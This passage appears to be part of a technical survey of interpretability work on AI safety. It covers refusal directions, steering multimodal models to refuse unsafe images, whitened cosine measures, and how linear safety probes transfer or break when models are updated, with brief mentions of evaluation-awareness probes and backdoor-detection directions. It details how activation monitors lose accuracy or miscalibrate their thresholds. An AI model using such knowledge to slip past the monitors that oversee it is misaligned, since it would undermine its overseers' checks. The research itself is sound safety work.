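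For some calibration models, the score was a poor guide to behaviour. Two Llama versions had similar scores on direct requests, 0.074 and 0.064, but complied with 28% and 94% of harmful requests. In the Gemma family, a version that scored −0.026 complied with 8%, and one that scored −0.044 complied with 76%. Huang and colleagues reasonably recommend using the score to decide which models to test first, but a normal score is not enough to justify skipping the behavioural test.

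### Neutral images as a zero point

Refusal training uses mostly text, and models that also accept images often answer harmful visual requests. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested whether a refusal direction derived from text could make such models refuse unsafe images. The method measures how far an activation lies along the direction and, if the value is positive, pushes the activation further towards refusal.

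Without a correction, the method also made models refuse safe images. Images have a different average activation from text, and part of that difference lies along the refusal direction. For example, suppose being an image adds 6 along this direction, while safe content adds −2 and unsafe content adds 2. A safe image then totals 4 and an unsafe one 8, so the method pushes both towards refusal. Subtracting 6 from each gives −2 and 2, so the method affects only the unsafe image.

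D'Incà and colleagues estimate the image component by averaging activations for randomly coloured images, which have no safety content. This is a form of group-wise centring that needs no harmful pictures. The table gives the share of safe and unsafe images that three models refused to describe:

| Model | No steering: safe, unsafe | With centring: safe, unsafe | Without centring: safe, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
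| Molmo2 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 7.3%, 68.1% | 99.2%, 97.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5%, 11.2% | 10.3%, 70.4% | 63.9%, 72.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.1%, 18.2% | 1.3%, 43.3% | 4.0%, 26.4% |

They also report that centring increased the gap between the average cosines of unsafe and safe images with the refusal direction. This gap can grow because centred vectors are shorter, so a larger gap does not mean the images became easier to tell apart. In the example, the distance along the direction is 4 both before and after centring, and a threshold of 6 on the original values would separate the images just as well. Centring helps here because it puts zero in the right place for a method that acts only on positive values.

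One average may not suit every kind of image. With centring, Qwen3.5 refused to describe only 0.6% of the safe images, but its accuracy on a set of exam questions with pictures fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. Randomly coloured images may be a poor baseline for exam diagrams, although D'Incà and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Whitening with 600 samples

Training on harmless material can also weaken refusal. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. Afterward, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. To find out why, the researchers compared a safety direction (refusals minus compliant answers) with a reasoning direction (correct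 solutions minus the model's own wrong ones).

They used a whitened cosine to correct for anisotropy:

$$\cos_w(R,S)=\frac{R^\top\Sigma_\tau^{-1}S}{\sqrt{(R^\top\Sigma_\tau^{-1}R)(S^\top\Sigma_\tau^{-1}S)}},\qquad \Sigma_\tau=\Sigma+0.001\,I.$$

It was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one. In the layers that Zhu and colleagues considered most relevant to safety, it averaged about −0.13 in both models. They interpret the negative sign to mean that better reasoning slightly but systematically reduces safety.

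The covariance estimate uses only 600 activations, while the layers have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. After centring, the activations span at most 599 dimensions, so at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one have an estimated variance of exactly zero, whatever their true variance. The ridge term raises these zeros to 0.001, and inverting the matrix then gives each of those directions a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for an observed direction with a variance of 1.

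Even a small component in the unobserved directions can then decide the result. Suppose two unit vectors each have 99% of their squared length along the same observed direction with a variance of 1. The remaining 1% lies along an unobserved direction, with opposite signs. Their ordinary cosine is 0.98. In the whitened cosine, the observed part contributes 0.99 to the numerator and the unobserved part −10, so the score is

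$$\frac{0.99-10}{0.99+10}=-0.82.$$

Unless the directions lie almost entirely within the observed part of the space, the procedure is nearly the same as deleting up to 599 principal components and taking an ordinary cosine of what remains. This removes dominant directions but does not equalise the variances of the rest.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the covariance from activations at the end of prompts, but took both concept directions from the end of complete answers. Activations at the end of an answer may vary strongly along directions in which they hardly vary at the end of a prompt, and the formula would give those directions a very large weight.

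It is therefore unclear whether −0.13 is more than chance. If the unobserved directions had equal variance, the standard deviation would be 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.018 for the larger one, and −0.13 would be far outside the range of chance. If the participation ratio of those directions were only 50, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and −0.13 would be less than one standard deviation from zero. The sign is the same in many consecutive layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each layer passes most of its activations on to the next. Some values in the larger model's last layers are much more negative, down to −0.75, and are unlikely to be due to chance. A shared difference in writing style could still contribute to them, since every refusal used the same template, and the correct solutions came from reference answers while the model wrote the wrong ones.

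The measured effects of fine-tuning only partly fit the whitened cosines. In the larger model, activations moved away from the safety direction in all the selected layers. In the smaller one, they moved towards it in some layers and away in others, with an average shift close to zero, although the whitened cosines were about the same in both models.

The safety direction was still useful for training, and this result does not depend on whitening. When Zhu and colleagues penalised movement along the safety direction in the selected layers, the larger model fulfilled 11.3% of harmful requests instead of 25.3%. The smaller model's rate fell only to 18.7% until they extended the penalty to more layers. They could test the claim about reasoning and safety by estimating the covariance from tens of thousands of activations at the ends of answers, then checking whether the sign stays negative when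 the ridge term is 0.1 or 1 instead of 0.001.

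## Whether similarity scores predict that a safety probe transfers

A linear probe for harmful requests multiplies a model's activations by fixed weights, adds the results, and flags a request if the total exceeds a threshold. Running the probe takes almost no compute, but training it requires labelled prompts and access to the model's activations. Developers replace models often, so an auditor would like to reuse one probe on each new version. If a similarity score between the old and new models predicted how well the probe works on the new one, the auditor could conveniently use it to decide whether reuse is safe.

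### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

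The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, it is safe to explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on prompt types excluded from its training data. A separate set of 2,474 prompts contained 500 ordinary instructions and, from OR-Bench, 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic requests.

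The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If one unsafe and one safe prompt are drawn at random, the AUC is how often the probe gives the unsafe one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Tsatsos also computed each model's safety direction, the mean activation for unsafe prompts minus the mean for safe ones, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and its successor's.

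| Base model | Successor | Angle | Cosine of angle | Share of separation kept | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 | −0.015 |
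| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The safety directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from the base models' 0.88 to 0.93. Small losses remain possible, since the confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to −0.045. The true uncertainty is larger because the test folds share most of their training prompts.

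Tsatsos sees no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC. The published XSTest values do suggest one, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the eight successors, but the correlation on OR-Bench is close to zero. Because no probe failed, the study can't show whether a large angle predicts failure.

### Why a rotated probe can still work

Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 2 apart along the first coordinate. A probe that reads only this coordinate has an AUC of 0.92. In a successor model, the centres are still 2 apart along the first coordinate and also 1.15 apart along the second. The safety direction has rotated by 30 degrees, but the probe's AUC is still 0.92.

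A new probe could use both coordinates, and the distance between the centres across both is 2.31. The old probe therefore keeps 2/2.31, or 87% (the cosine of 30 degrees), of the separation available in the successor. If the total distance had stayed at 2, the old probe would still have kept 87%, but its AUC would have fallen to 0.89.

The classes did become easier to separate in the real successors. In all eight cases, a probe trained and tested on the successor had an AUC 0.003 to 0.052 higher than one trained and tested on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly finds that post-training lowers the error of probes for truth in OLMo-3. This extra separation offsets some of the loss from rotation. For the four distilled models, in the order of the table, the cosine rule combined with the AUC of each successor's own probe predicts changes of about −0.045, −0.022, −0.010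 and +0.001. Even the simplest theory therefore predicts only a small loss at 35 degrees, but at 60 degrees it predicts that an AUC of 0.93 would fall to 0.77.

The distilled models kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than the cosine predicts, but the interval for this excess includes zero for three of the four. The instruction-tuned models kept more than predicted in two cases and less in the other two. If the distilled models' excess is real, unequal variance could explain it. If the standard deviation along the second coordinate of the example were 3, a new probe would gain little from that coordinate and the old probe would keep 98% of the separation, even though the safety directions would still be 30 degrees apart.

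### Raw and scaled cosines

Tsatsos computed these angles after dividing each coordinate of the activations by the base model's standard deviation in that coordinate. Without this scaling, the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight folds, because a few very large coordinates dominated it. With scaling, the cosine averaged 0.820, with an interval of ±0.007. Part of the spread in the unscaled cosines may come from the choice of layer, since one fold used the model's last layer and the other seven used layers 17 to 19.

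A high-variance coordinate can make the raw cosine change from one sample of prompts to the next. For example, the directions (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a raw cosine of 0.99. If another sample gives both directions a first coordinate of 1 instead of 10, the raw cosine falls to 0.5. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives a cosine of 0.04 in the first sample and almost exactly 0 in the second.

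The rotation was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it is longer than the median, and 35 ways of splitting the eight groups of prompts in half. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 splits in three families and slightly less in the fourth. These differences were about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

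Sampling error can also lower the cosine between two directions. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) measures this effect by computing safety directions from two halves of the same data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, the two directions had a cosine of 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer. A published cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size. In Varshney's test with 89 prompts per class, the directions before and after 4-bit quantisation had a cosine of 0.965. Directions from two halves of the 4-bit model's data had a cosine of 0.980, so the direction probably did rotate. In Tsatsos's control test, correcting for sampling error changed no cosine by more than 0.03, too little to explain the rotation in that study.

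### Transfer does not prove that a probe detects harm

A probe that detects alarming language would transfer as well as one that detects harm, provided both models represent alarming language. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, where the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher.

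At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and 38–68% of them when applied to the distilled models. A stable AUC on XSTest did not reveal these false alarms. Changing the threshold would not easily fix the problem, because a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

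### Stable rankings and broken thresholds

A deployed probe needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the model while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. When they replaced Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC fell by only 0.0058. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 instead lowered detection of harmful prompts from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC stayed above 0.97.

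If benign scores follow a bell curve, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases a false-positive rate of 1% to 15%. The AUC doesn't change if harmful scores rise by the same amount. In practice the spread of the scores changed too. Shire and Kim had predicted in advance that the change in the mean and spread of benign scores would account for the new false-positive rate. It did so to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of the 63 cases for which they had registered the prediction.

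CKA gave little indication that the safety probe would transfer poorly between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled. Neither CKA nor the cosine between two safety directions changes when all activations shift equally. Removing that shift helps when comparing which inputs a model treats as alike, but a probe's fixed threshold depends on it.

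Even the cosine between the shift caused by fine-tuning and the probe's direction can mislead. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and found a cosine of only 0.035 to 0.046 between the average shift of benign prompts and the probe's direction at one layer. But the shift was so large that its small component along the probe's direction mattered, and across layers the false-positive rate was typically 5 to 10 times off its target.

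In nine tests, scoring stored benign prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the probe's false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, without new labels. This measures the probe directly and takes about as much work as computing CKA.

A probe's ranking of examples can also degrade when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal on two models. Quantisation lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests, while LoRA-type fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for private information failed most often and refusal probes least. In a sample of 42 tests, retraining the probes on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

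Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while the other two studies averaged over several tokens or all of them. This may partly explain why Duan saw larger losses. When Shire and Kim read only the last token in a side test, one AUC fell by 0.048, but they had also reselected the layer and the probe's settings. In Duan's check, probes that read the model's response lost at least as much as those that read the prompt, so the losses are not limited to the prompt's last token.

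Before the update, Duan could partly predict the losses, mostly from the type of probe, the type of update and the layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.669 with these three factors and 0.703 after adding the probe's measured quality and the geometry of the base model's activations.

Very high similarity is more informative when the measure is also sensitive to shifts. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions that had only undergone reinforcement learning. The two models' uncentred activations on the same prompt had an average cosine of at least 0.9998, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Later stages of post-training also seem to change probe directions less than the first. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined probes that detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In Olmo models, the probe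 directions of the base and post-trained versions had cosines of 0.72 and 0.83, depending on model size, while those of successive post-trained versions had cosines of at least 0.998.

### Moving a probe between unrelated models

A model shares coordinates with the base model it was trained from because training starts from the base model's weights, but models from different families don't share coordinates. Tsatsos recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

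A researcher must therefore first fit a map between the two spaces. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using 12,800 neutral texts with no labels for the concepts they wanted to transfer. If $h_A\approx Mh_B+b$ predicts model A's activations from model B's, a probe with weights $w$ in model A becomes

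$$w\cdot(Mh_B+b)=(M^\top w)\cdot h_B+w\cdot b,$$

so its weights in model B are $M^\top w$.

The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUC. On Tsatsos's separation scale, they kept 65–79%, compared with 88–99% for successors of a shared base model. This comparison is rough because the concepts and methods differ. The transfer results are still good evidence that a general linear map can match how unrelated models represent these two concepts, but the study did not test harmful requests or fixed thresholds across families.

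The map's overall quality was a poor predictor of the probe's success. On the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, the maps explained only 13–47% of the variance in the target's activations. That measure weights directions by their variance, as CKA does, while the probe depends on the map being accurate along only one direction.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred steering vectors, each the difference between two class means. The transferred vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, this share was lower than the share of above-chance AUC that the probe kept. The maps may cause some of the loss.

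The best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. A small $\lambda$ strongly reduces the weight of high-variance directions, while a very large one leaves the mean difference unchanged. Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per coordinate, with AUCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best-detecting direction had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect at the same side effect on neutral text. Correcting for unequal variance can therefore improve a probe and weaken a steering vector.

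The similarity of the activation differences used to build a steering vector helps predict whether it will work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each example pairs an answer that shows the behaviour with one that does not, and subtracting their activations gives a difference vector. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose difference vectors pointed in similar directions, and for those where the two kinds of answer were better separated along the steering direction. But the vectors could also point in similar directions because the examples share a formatting difference that lies in a high-variance direction.

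Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. High agreement within one training set is a useful sign, but two finished vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects.

### Geometric similarity and functional interchangeability

A geometric score measures how similarly two models arrange their representations. Two models are functionally interchangeable if a component from one, such as a probe or steering vector, does the same job in the other, which has to be tested by using the component there. Models can have similar geometry without being interchangeable, and the reverse is also possible. In the probe study, the safety directions rotated by up to 35 degrees and the probes still ranked prompts well. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B arrange their representations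 of emotions similarly but respond very differently to a user who insists on a wrong answer. Removing another model's misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its answers more misaligned.

Similar geometry also does not show that two models solve a task the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare many variants of each model instead of one pair. They create variants by altering components that do not affect the task, then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The congruity score is 1 if each is closer about half the time, meaning this test cannot distinguish the two models, and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

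A test of congruity used sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Measuring congruity requires knowing which components matter for the task, which is hard to establish in large models. The measure also allows any linear map between the representations, so two models with high congruity could still need different probe weights and thresholds.
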